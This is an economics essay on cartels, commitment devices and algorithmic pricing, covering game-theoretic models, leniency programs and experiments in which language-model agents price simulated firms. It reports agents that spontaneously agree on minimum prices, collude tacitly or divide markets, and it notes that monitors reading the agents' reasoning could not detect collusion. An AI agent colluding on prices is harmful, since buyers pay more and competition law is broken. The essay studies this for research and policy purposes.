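A commitment device that blocks low prices outright removes several of the usual obstacles to a cartel. The firms it binds cannot cheat, however many sellers there are and however rarely they sell, so two makers of fighter jets could bind themselves for a single bid. Even a firm close to bankruptcy, which has little reason to wait for future profits, could not cheat, whereas it might be unable to raise the deposit for a bond.

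Binding commitments also make booms less of a problem for a cartel. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that cheating is most tempting when demand is temporarily high, so a cartel may have to lower its price in a boom to keep its members from cheating. A cartel whose members can't undercut the agreed price doesn't have to do this. Sellers relying on a bond would have to increase it, because the gain from cheating rises in proportion to demand.

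### What the device leaves unsolved

Promises among the five sellers don't bind a sixth. An ordinary cartel can cut its price when a newcomer arrives, but sellers whose software blocks any price below 20 would lose every customer to a newcomer charging 19.99. They would need a clause that suspends the minimum when an outsider undercuts it, and a member could exploit that clause by secretly setting up its own outside seller. Entry can happen quickly, and enforceable promises among members would not have helped the vitamin B6 cartel withstand it. According to Levenstein and Suslow, Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up.

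Unequal costs make it harder to agree on a price. If one of the five could make the product for 6 instead of 10, its best price as a monopolist would be 18, while the others would still want 20. The group would earn most if the cheapest producer made everything and paid the others to stay idle. A smart contract could handle those payments, but not if costs vary and each firm knows only its own. Ellison illustrates the difficulty with two paving companies bidding for a city's road repairs. They want the company with the lower cost to win each job, so each has a reason to claim a low cost. When both do, they can take turns, which works if they are patient enough. A device could enforce the turns but would not reveal what a job really costs each company.

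The sellers still have to bargain over how to divide the profit, and these disputes can look like cheating to outsiders. In a cartel of insulated-pipe makers, Løgstør refused the terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB. Prices in major markets then fell by 20 percent, although the members kept meeting.

The terms they choose may soon be out of date. If demand falls so that buyers want 24 − *p* units instead of 30 − *p*, the best price for the sellers is 17, which would earn them 49 in total. At the agreed price of 20, they earn only 40. They could write a formula for adjusting the price if they could foresee what would change and measure it reliably. Schrepel acknowledges that smart contracts are inflexible and that a cartel's ability to adapt affects how long it lasts. Members could leave part of the agreement outside the code, but would then have to trust one another on that part.

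Finally, a seller can charge 20 and still compete in ways the device doesn't record, for example with free delivery or a better product. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey describes how American sugar refiners met weekly to deal with this sort of problem, writing new rules as members found new ways to cheat. A refiner accused of breaking the rules could argue its innocence before the industry's Sugar Institute. AI agents could perhaps renegotiate faster, but they would still have to notice each new kind of cheating and agree on a rule against it.

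### How real cartels end

Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least 7. Schmal (2024), in *Polycentric governance in collusive agreements*, used OECD data on 191 cartels discovered between 2012 and 2018 and found an average duration of 5.8 years.

Cheating seems to have ended few of these cartels. Almost 80 percent of Levenstein and Suslow's sample ended when competition authorities intervened. About one in six had already broken up because of cheating or growing competition from outsiders. Levenstein and Suslow identified cheating as the main cause in only six cases, and even those cartels had lasted 7.7 years on average. In many others, members cheated from time to time and the cartel continued.

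The case studies in the 2006 survey support the same conclusion. Cheating ended three of the 50 cartel episodes, while entry ended more than a third and bargaining problems about a quarter. Statistical studies of international cartels attribute between 24 and 59 percent of breakdowns to "cheating and disagreement", but this category combines two problems, and a commitment device could solve only the cheating.

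The recorded reason for a cartel's end can also be misleading. While under prosecution over vitamins, the French company Rhône-Poulenc reported its cartel in methionine, a feed additive. That cartel had almost stopped affecting prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. Some cartels recorded as ended by authorities had therefore probably failed already, and a few may have failed because of cheating.

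Cartels put a lot of effort into preventing cheating. Eighty percent of the 81 cartels in the sample exchanged data on sales, production or prices, and all of them held meetings in person. In a third, members that sold too much had to compensate those that sold too little, usually by buying some of their output. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with such compensation schemes were significantly less likely to collapse on their own. Cartels that punished members, about a fifth of the sample, were more likely to collapse. Cartels probably resort to punishment when they are already in trouble, so this finding doesn't mean that a bond would be destabilizing, but it does suggest that a penalty won't rescue a cartel whose members disagree about the terms.

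An outside body that collects the members' figures is the closest thing in these data to a commitment device. A Zurich company called Fides, for example, gathered reports on orders, production and sales from European cartonboard makers and sent back the totals. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with an active trade association were less likely to collapse on their own. Schmal found no significant link between having a third party and how long a cartel lasted, but only 14 of the cartels had a third party, too few to settle whether there is a link.

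The evidence fits the theory's prediction about impatience better than its prediction about cartel size. A cartel was more likely to break up if one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments, as one would expect of a firm that can't wait for future profits. The condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n* implies that cartels with more members should be more fragile, but neither study found that they were shorter-lived. Schmal suggests that large cartels may gain stability by spreading decisions among several centers, though the data don't allow a direct test of this. A simpler explanation is that large cartels form only where something else holds them together, such as the trade associations that many in Levenstein and Suslow's sample relied on.

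Weak enforcement of their agreements therefore seldom limited how long the cartels in these samples lasted. Better enforcement would have spared them some meetings and monitoring, and perhaps some price wars, but most would still have faced the authorities, new competitors and their own disagreements. The samples provide much less evidence about markets where cheating was so tempting that a cartel never formed, or collapsed before anyone noticed. Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that data from prosecutions tend to miss short-lived cartels. A commitment device would make the most difference in those markets, which probably have many sellers, infrequent orders or privately negotiated prices. It would therefore be more likely to create cartels where there are none today than to add many years to the kind that authorities already catch.

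## High prices from one-sided commitments

The five sellers' price block worked only if all of them installed it. Other commitments raise prices even when only one seller makes them. A seller might choose a pricing algorithm that checks a rival's price every few minutes and adjusts its own in response. It may do so hundreds of times before anyone revises the rule behind it. Until then, the seller is committed to that way of reacting, and the rival has to plan around it.

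### Two sellers and four rules

Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, study two sellers that each choose a rule for setting their own price in response to the other's. The rules react almost instantly, but the sellers can revise them only at random times, perhaps a few times a year. Suppose there are only two prices, a low competitive price and a high monopoly price. Each seller earns 1 if both charge the low price and 2 if both charge the high price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

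With two prices there are four possible rules: always low, always high, copy the rival (tit-for-tat), and do the opposite of the rival. Suppose seller A always charges the low price, and seller B can choose a rule.

1. "Always low" and tit-for-tat both earn B 1 for now, because tit-for-tat copies A's low price.
2. The difference appears when A next revises its rule. If B plays tit-for-tat, A can earn 2 by raising its price, because B's algorithm follows at once. A can't earn 3, because B's algorithm would copy a price cut just as quickly.
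3. A therefore raises its price, and it also switches to tit-for-tat. If it chose "always high" instead, B could later switch to the low price and leave A with nothing.
4. B can foresee all this, so it prefers tit-for-tat from the start.

With these payoffs, the monopoly price is the only outcome, although the sellers never communicate. They don't need to be patient either, because a seller that cuts its price gains only until the other algorithm reacts. They also don't need to read each other's code, as they would in a program equilibrium, because each can work out the other's rule by trying every price once and watching the response.

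With other payoffs, the sellers can end up taking turns undercutting each other, but Lamba and Zhuk rule this out for two standard models of demand. They show that with more than two possible prices, neither seller earns less than under competition, and at least one eventually earns about half the monopoly profit or more.

These results assume that each seller responds only to the rival's current rule. Lamba and Zhuk's *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (2026) drops this assumption. The monopoly price is then the only outcome if sellers give little weight to what happens after the next revision. In the example above, this holds when the weight is 0.4, but at 0.85 many outcomes are possible, including competition. A realistic weight is about 0.99, which corresponds to five revisions a year and 5 percent interest. Lamba and Zhuk still expect high prices, because sustaining competition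 would take long, irregular sequences of rules that they find implausible. Their judgment is reasonable, but it makes high prices likely rather than inevitable in their model.

### A fast seller and a slow one

Competing sellers often have unequal pricing software. Brown and MacKay (2020), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices hourly, one daily and two weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 percent more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers about 30 percent more.

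In Brown and MacKay's explanation, the fast retailer has in effect committed to beat whatever price the slow one sets. The slow retailer knows that a price cut will win few customers before the fast one responds, so it competes less hard. The fast retailer can then also charge more and still be cheaper. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the five retailers and estimated that unequal technology raised average prices by 5.2 percent and profits by 9.6 percent. These figures come from a simulation, and the slow retailers may also have charged more for other reasons, such as loyal customers.

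Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, consider a fast firm that also keeps the same rule for many periods. Its rival cares only about profit in the current period, which makes ordinary collusion impossible. In their main example, production costs nothing, and a firm that charges *p* while the other charges *q* sells 1 − 0.75*p* + 0.5*q* units. The table shows what happens when the fast firm can react instantly, commit fully, or do both:

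| | Fast firm's price | Rival's price | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With both advantages, the fast firm charges 1.93 as long as its rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the fast firm's algorithm switches to the most profitable response. The rival's best alternative price is 1.14. The fast firm would respond with 1.05, and the rival would earn 0.76, the same as it earns at 2.15, so it has no reason to change its price. If the fast firm couldn't react, the rival could cut its price to 1.31 and earn about 1.29.

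Commitment stops the fast firm from making a price cut that would undermine its own strategy. While the rival charges 2.15, the fast firm could earn about 1.44 by cutting its price to 1.38, but a rival that expected that cut would not charge 2.15.

Brown and MacKay call this coercion. The rival earns barely more than it would under competition, and buyers are worse off than if the two firms had colluded.

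The rival doesn't have to know about the algorithm. Suppose it moves its price in whichever direction has been raising its profit, while the fast firm changes its price in proportion. The rival then wins fewer customers by cutting its price, and loses fewer by raising it, than it otherwise would. It settles on a price above the competitive level, though no higher than the collusive one. In a revised version of their paper, Brown and MacKay report that simulated markets with a learning rival quickly reach the coercive outcome.

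The model doesn't show that any particular company does this. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, alleging that it used a secret algorithm to identify products whose prices rivals tended to match, raise those prices, and keep them high once the rivals followed. Amazon rejects the allegations and the case is ongoing, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*.

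### Learning without regret

In both models, a seller's algorithm responds to the other seller's price cuts, which works as a threat. A regulator might therefore hope to keep prices low by allowing only algorithms that can't make threats. Computer scientists have tested this idea with algorithms that learn to minimize regret.

Regret is the difference between what a seller earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. If the seller charged *p*ₜ in round *t*, its rival charged *q*ₜ, and *u* is the seller's profit, its regret is:

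maxₚ Σₜ *u*(*p*, *q*ₜ) − Σₜ *u*(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ)

A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per round shrinks toward zero, or below it, whatever the rival does. A no-swap-regret algorithm also guarantees that, in hindsight, the seller couldn't have gained noticeably by replacing every use of one price with another, such as charging 19 whenever it had charged 20.

If two sellers both use no-swap-regret algorithms, their prices become competitive. Suppose both often charged 20. Each would have earned more by charging 19 in those rounds, so the algorithms would move away from 20, and then from 19 for the same reason. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that Jason Hartline and two graduate students proved this result for a model of price competition in 2024.

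The weaker no-regret property doesn't guarantee competition. Two sellers' prices could rise and fall together, with both charging 20 in one round and 13 in the next. A seller that always charged 19 would have sold nothing in the rounds when its rival charged 13, so it may not regret varying its price. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that no-regret algorithms can sustain very high prices in this way, although the pair of algorithms it simulated for a million rounds reached the competitive price.

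All these results require both sellers to use a suitable algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where only one does. The other seller draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, whatever its rival does, so it can't make threats.

A simple case shows why prices stay high. Suppose buyers will pay up to 1, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller gets every sale. The second seller picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is largest at 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25 per round. The random seller undercuts it half the time and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, while competition would have brought the price close to zero.

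The random seller can do better by choosing high prices more often. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated that with the best distribution of prices, each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay about 0.74, roughly three quarters of the monopoly price. They call such prices "near monopoly", but their general proof guarantees the random seller only about 1 percent of monopoly revenue.

The arrangement is also stable if the learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. Against such a learner, no other strategy does noticeably better than the best fixed distribution, and the learner is already responding well to that distribution.

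In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) objects to calling this collusion, because collusion takes at least two participants and only the random seller is behaving uncompetitively. The learner is doing exactly what a competitive seller should do. Hartline is right that the learner isn't an accomplice, but buyers pay the same high price whatever the arrangement is called. Hartline also accepts that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulative seller from one that prices naively, and would then have to restrict both. Aaron Roth, who coauthored *Algorithmic Collusion without Threats*, told Quanta Magazine that one way to have regret "is just to be kind of dumb", which has historically been legal.

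### Price-matching guarantees

Shops made similar commitments long before they had pricing software, by promising to match any lower price a customer found elsewhere. These promises can discourage price cuts, even though they look like a favor to customers. Suppose all five sellers charge 20 and promise to match. If one cuts its price to 19 and the others match it, the first seller's profit falls from 20 to 19.80. Each seller also has its own reason to make the promise, since a seller that stayed at 20 after another cut its price would sell nothing.

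The guarantee is much weaker if customers don't use it. Suppose one customer in ten goes to the cheaper seller instead of claiming a match. The seller that cuts its price then earns 27.72, so cutting the price is profitable. A guarantee also directly helps customers who have a favorite shop and find a lower price elsewhere. Whether guarantees hurt buyers overall therefore depends partly on how many people claim them. Software that matches prices automatically for everyone removes this weakness because no customer has to ask.

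Economists have argued since the 1980s that price-matching guarantees can be anticompetitive. Brown and MacKay cite laboratory experiments in which people who used automated price matching earned more than those who set prices by hand. However, firms in their 2020 model don't choose price-matching guarantees. In their 2025 model, if a fast firm instantly matches the price of an otherwise identical rival, the result is exactly the collusive price, but with strong commitment the fast firm would earn more from a harsher response. Price matching may therefore be harmful where firms use it, even though a sophisticated firm might pick a different rule.

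### What a search for an agreement would miss

The five sellers' block was a joint arrangement, which an investigator could look for. In the models discussed here, high prices don't require one. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, each seller chooses a rule because it is profitable given the rival's rule. The coerced rival in Brown and MacKay's model is closer to a victim than a partner, and the learner in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model may not know what its competitor is doing.

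A test based only on whether firms agreed would therefore miss some commitments that harm buyers as much as a cartel does. Lamba and Zhuk think high prices reached in this way fall outside standard antitrust law. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that the law can apply to tacit collusion by algorithms, but that argument would not obviously cover a firm that acts alone to coerce its rival.

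Looking only at prices would create the opposite problem, because a high price might come from a coercive rule, a slow retailer or a seller that is bad at pricing. An authority would have to examine the rule itself to see what it does to a rival that cuts its price. Even this would not expose the random seller, whose prices don't respond to anyone.

### How much the models leave out

Most of these results are for two sellers. In Brown and MacKay's calculations, prices under coercion are roughly double the competitive level with one rival and still 18 percent above it with ten. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* finds that simple rules can raise prices with as many as five sellers. However, when products are close substitutes, a simple rule facing a learning algorithm can set off cycles of undercutting instead.

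The models also leave out much of the uncertainty that sellers face. In the coercion example, the rival earns the same whether it charges 2.15 or 1.14, so a small error in the fast firm's estimate of demand could lead the rival to cut its price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues assume that buyers purchase the same total amount at any price up to the maximum, so high prices never drive customers out of the market.

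None of the three main models includes new competitors, which often break up real cartels. A newcomer could undercut two sellers that copy each other's high price, unless the sellers' algorithms also responded to the newcomer. The prospect of an instant response might also keep the newcomer out.

Evidence from fuel markets is mixed. Lamba and Zhuk cite a study of German gas stations in which pricing software raised margins in two-station markets only if both stations adopted it. This result fits their model better than one in which a single fast firm coerces a slow one. But in a study cited by Brown and MacKay, a fuel retailer could no longer track rivals' prices quickly after a legal settlement, and the resulting differences in speed raised prices.

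## What AI agents do when they set prices

In the theory of cartels and pricing algorithms, sellers work out their best strategy. Language models may not do this, so researchers have put them in charge of simulated firms and recorded the prices they set. In some experiments the agents can talk to one another, and in others they see only their rivals' prices.

### Agents that can talk

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a price game with three to eight Claude agents. Each agent tried to maximize its own profit and paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

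*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which agents behaved similarly. Models from every major developer used an optional chat to form cartels and set price floors without being told to. However, the instructions described each agent as a pure execution algorithm whose only goal was profit, which leaves less room for legal caution than a real company's instructions might. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, agents that could communicate sometimes voiced concerns about collusion.

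AI agents that can communicate don't always cooperate. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their payoffs. Anthropic's explanation is that agents running the same model tend to act alike in similar circumstances, so they make the same mistakes at the same time.

### Agents that see only prices

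When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents in its price game, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion. But matching alone doesn't show that prices were high, because competing sellers of an identical product also end up charging the same price.

Many other experiments avoid this problem by using a simulated market whose competitive and monopoly prices researchers can calculate. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used it in 2020 to study Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how well each price pays off in each situation. Products differ slightly and cost 1 to make. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Researchers then measure what share of the possible gain from collusion the sellers capture:

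share = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the profit under competition, and πᴹ is the profit if the sellers act as one monopolist. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, repeated the 2020 experiment and confirmed its results. The Q-learning sellers captured 70 to 90 percent of the gain, and they punished price cuts with a price war before returning to high prices.

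Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put language models in a four-seller version of this market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models, with their reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 periods. The table shows eight of them, measured over the last 50 periods:

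| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Share of monopoly gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
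| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The outcome depended heavily on which models were present. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models mostly stopped changing them. A market with two Gemini sellers started higher and tended to settle higher. Most of the differences between individual mixtures of models could be due to chance after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The evidence is stronger for the low prices in the market with one seller of each model.

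The sellers that kept prices high did not earn the most. In markets that paired Gemini with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. This small difference gave the DeepSeek sellers 87 percent of the monopoly gain and the Gemini sellers 59 percent. Lee points out that an authority looking for the firm that led the price up would find the one that gained least.

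Lee adapted the instructions from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Fish and colleagues ran two GPT-4 sellers against each other 42 times, for 300 periods each. The instructions stressed profit in half of the runs, and in the other half they added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but the profit-focused instructions led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. For a 2026 update, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after their original runs. It charged 1.79 on average and captured 43 percent of the monopoly gain.

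Fish and colleagues argue that language models make this kind of collusion more practical. Q-learning algorithms need long, costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit, whereas a language model can set reasonable prices from the start.

Agents can also avoid competing by dividing the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms run by agents chose how much of two goods to produce over 50 rounds. In one GPT-4.1 run, each firm was slightly better at making one of the goods and ended up as its only seller. Buyers' surplus, what their purchases were worth to them minus what they paid, fell to about 73 percent of its competitive level. Neither firm returned to the market it had left, although doing so would have raised its short-run profit.

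### Telling collusion from bad pricing

A high price can also be a mistake. Lee's GPT sellers charged more on average than a monopolist would, and earned less than they would have by competing. This market would look competitive if judged by profit alone, so Lee also tracked prices and recorded overpricing separately. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, prices froze at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

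Lee's more profitable markets also lacked much of the punishment that normally sustains a cartel. After period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the period after a rival undercut them only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers only 18 percent. Undercutting would have been profitable at first, since a seller that dropped to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Prices probably stayed high mainly because the models had stopped experimenting. Buyers pay the same high price whether punishment or inertia sustains it, but a price sustained by inertia could fall once any seller starts looking for a more profitable one.

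*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, by Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), contains experiments in which bad pricing is even easier to mistake for collusion. Two sellers ran a small, 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They started within 0.05 of the competitive price, so a high price later could not simply be left over from a high opening price. They were told only to maximize profit, and over 300 periods they charged 1.67 on average and captured 44 percent of the monopoly gain.

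When Riemer and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion, the average price rose to 1.90, but the share of the gain they captured fell to 19 percent. Two sellers that both held steady at 1.90 would have captured nearly all of it, so the agents' prices must have varied widely. Adding Wikipedia's definition of a cartel to the instructions raised the average price to 2.07 and left profits near the competitive level. The model also had trouble following other instructions. Even when told to minimize its price, it charged 1.32, well above its cost of 1. This makes it hard to know how much of the original 44 percent came from strategy. Riemer and colleagues report that similar instructions worked better with the more capable GPT-5.4.

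Fish and colleagues looked more directly for strategy in the agents' pricing. They first checked that GPT-4 could price well as a monopolist. Each agent in their market wrote itself a plan for the next period, so the researchers could return to an earlier point in a run, replace the plan, and see whether the price changed. A plan to avoid a price war raised the price by about 0.04, and a plan to undercut the rival lowered it by about the same amount, so the written plans had only a small effect on prices. Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war.

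Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to follow each other's price changes. In the runs with the higher prices, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about one cent by the other in the next period. They interpret this as reward and punishment. If so, the punishment is much milder than the price wars of the Q-learning sellers.

Written reasoning can also be misleading, because it may not mention collusion even when an agent's prices are close to a cartel's. Riemer and colleagues identified moments in their runs that led to unusually high or low profits, and used them to find a direction in the model's internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken. Pushing the model one way cut the sellers' share of the monopoly gain to 1 percent, and pushing it the other way raised the share to 78 percent. Other language models that read the agents' reasoning could not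 reliably tell these cases apart.

Another way to separate collusion from incompetence is to compare how the same agents price against different opponents. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a market where the cheaper seller of an identical product gets every sale, as with the five sellers. Language models earned more than standard learning algorithms that were still exploring, partly by undercutting them. But some of the language models kept prices well above cost when they faced copies of themselves. They were evidently able to undercut, so their high prices against copies are harder to attribute to incompetence.

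### When high prices break down

The main evidence against treating collusion as the normal outcome comes from Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They argue that experiments with identical sellers exaggerate the danger, because real firms will give their agents different goals and information. They mostly used a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters, and checked more carefully than most researchers do that it could set prices competently. The model came within 5 percent of the right price in most trials when given the demand formula, and found the monopoly price by experimenting when the formula was hidden.

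Keppo and colleagues then varied how patient the sellers were. In the instructions, they gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and told impatient sellers to consider only the current period. In another version, both sellers were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. The researchers later repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini.

The table shows the average prices. The shares of the monopoly gain follow from those prices if both sellers charge the average:

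| Sellers | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek share of gain | GPT-5-mini price | GPT-5-mini share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 91% | 2.31 | 14% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 49% | 2.00 | 96% |
| Only one sees the rival's prices | 1.58 | 36% | 2.09 | 83% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 1.05 | −175% |

The DeepSeek results fit the theory. Two impatient sellers priced competitively, so a failure to optimize probably doesn't explain why two patient sellers set high prices. Making one seller impatient, or hiding its rival's prices from it, lowered the price substantially. However, even a price 10 percent above the competitive level gave the sellers about half of the monopoly gain.

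Keppo and colleagues regard the GPT-5-mini results as consistent with this, because differences between sellers again lowered the price. But two patient GPT-5-mini sellers had charged far more than a monopolist would. Making them different brought the price down toward the monopoly level, where they would earn much more, so for this model the differences seem to have corrected a pricing mistake rather than restored competition.

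More sellers generally meant lower prices, but the effect was weaker than it first appears. Keppo and colleagues report that DeepSeek's prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. They compared all three with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. Using the right price for each market gives about 46, 23 and 15 percent. The three sellers charged 2.00 on average, exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but they still charged more than the competitive price.

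Pairing the DeepSeek model with a version less than half its size left the price at 1.78, although the two took more than twice as long to settle. When the DeepSeek model was paired with a Q-learning algorithm, the two never settled, and prices ended only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level.

Lee's results also suggest that using different models is not enough to ensure competition. Mixing models had no significant effect on average across Lee's markets. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly found that pairs of firms choosing how much to produce colluded about as much when they ran different models as when they ran the same one. Differences in patience or information seem more likely to lower prices than using different models.

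The same model can behave differently depending on how a firm uses it. In Bichler and colleagues' market, agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a single price each period could keep prices high. Other agents saw summaries of their own profits and, every 25 periods, chose how often to charge each possible price. When these agents faced each other, prices moved toward the competitive level, because failed attempts at a high price made them choose high prices less often. Checking only which model a firm uses and what instructions it gives could therefore miss what keeps its prices high.

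All these markets are simple, and researchers disagree about which way that biases the results. Riemer and colleagues argue that real markets could make collusion easier because they have stable competitors and predictable seasons. Keppo and colleagues expect the differences between real firms to make collusion harder. The second view has more experimental support so far, at least for differences in patience and information, but firms choose how to set up their agents and could make them more alike.

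### If the agents could bind themselves

None of these pricing experiments lets the sellers sign an enforceable contract or inspect one another's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents could read each other's programs, but they weren't setting prices. This research therefore hasn't tested the most worrying case for competition law, in which agents agree on a price and then bind themselves to it.

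The experiments in which agents could communicate suggest that agents could agree on the terms of such a contract when they all have the same costs. They are much weaker evidence about sellers with different costs or products, and human cartels of such sellers have often struggled to agree.

A contract could also prevent the cheating seen in some of these experiments, such as the joint defection in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma. In theory, it would make the most difference in markets like Lee's with one seller of each model, where the sellers captured only 2 percent of the monopoly gain. It could add little in the market that Gemini and Claude shared, because they already captured 92 percent of the gain without a contract.

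However, agents might refuse to sign a contract that names a minimum price. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not, and described price coordination as illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions. GPT-4 agents still kept prices high in the experiments, but nobody had asked them to agree to anything. A contract might prompt the same refusal as the direct question. But refusal is far from certain, since Anthropic's agents agreed to price floors within three rounds.

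If firms install software that blocks low prices, prices can stay high whether or not the agents would collude on their own. Experiments on how agents choose prices therefore can't rule out this danger.

Researchers could test the voluntary case by adding a contract to Lee's market with one seller of each model. The contract would set a minimum price and take effect only if all four sellers signed. The test would show whether they sign and what price they choose. Adding a fifth seller later would show how well the agreement survives outside competition.

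## Detection and leniency when cartel members cannot cheat

A contract between AI agents could stop cartel members from cheating one another, but they would still have to hide from the authorities. Authorities often learn of a cartel from one of its members, and they encourage members to report by offering leniency, which means a reduced penalty or none at all. A commitment device changes what a member can gain by reporting and may also change how much outsiders can see.

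### The race to confess

The United States has offered leniency since 1978 and the European Commission since 1996. Under the US program, the first company to report a cartel can escape criminal prosecution, as long as the Department of Justice doesn't already have evidence from someone else. Parker Poe's *Need for Speed* (2026) explains that the company receives a "marker" that holds its place in line, but it must then disclose promptly, cooperate fully and remedy the misconduct. A company that reports after a competitor or an individual can expect less favorable treatment.

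In the EU, the first cartel member to report can avoid the whole fine, and later ones can still earn reductions. In a recent case about car starter batteries, the company that reported the cartel avoided a $1.13 billion fine, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. Full immunity is much harder to get once an investigation has begun, because the Commission doesn't want companies to wait to see whether they get caught.

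Immunity from fines doesn't protect a company from its customers' claims for damages. Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026) reports that the Commission firmly opposes a British proposal to free the first leniency applicant from those claims.

Because only the first to report gets full immunity, a seller can be driven to confess just by the fear that another will. Suppose one of the five sellers believes that another is about to report. It will certainly pay the fine if it stays silent, but it may avoid the fine by reporting first. Even if all five rush to report at once, each has a one-in-five chance of immunity.

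### How often members report

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed 66 jurisdictions and found that 61 now have a leniency program. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reports that applications in OECD countries fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021. Applications recovered to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, then fell by 20 percent in 2024. Combining the yearly changes gives a 2024 level a little under two thirds of that in 2015. The yearly changes exclude the United States, where applications have reportedly also declined.

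The leniency program still matters a great deal in Europe. Two of the Commission's three cartel cases in 2025 began with an application for immunity or leniency, and in January 2026 its director for cartels, Maria Jaspers, called the volume of applications "healthy".

These numbers are hard to interpret because a drop in applications could mean fewer cartels or better-hidden ones. The OECD suggests possible explanations for the decline, including growth in damages claims and authorities relying so heavily on leniency that they put less effort into finding cartels themselves. None of the explanations involves commitment devices.

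### Whether leniency works

Researchers cannot count undetected cartels, so they have to infer the effect of leniency. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined 20 years of US cartel cases, spanning a major strengthening of the leniency program in 1993. If the reform improved detection, discoveries should have jumped at first, and if it also deterred new cartels, discoveries should later have fallen below their old level. The data were consistent with both effects.

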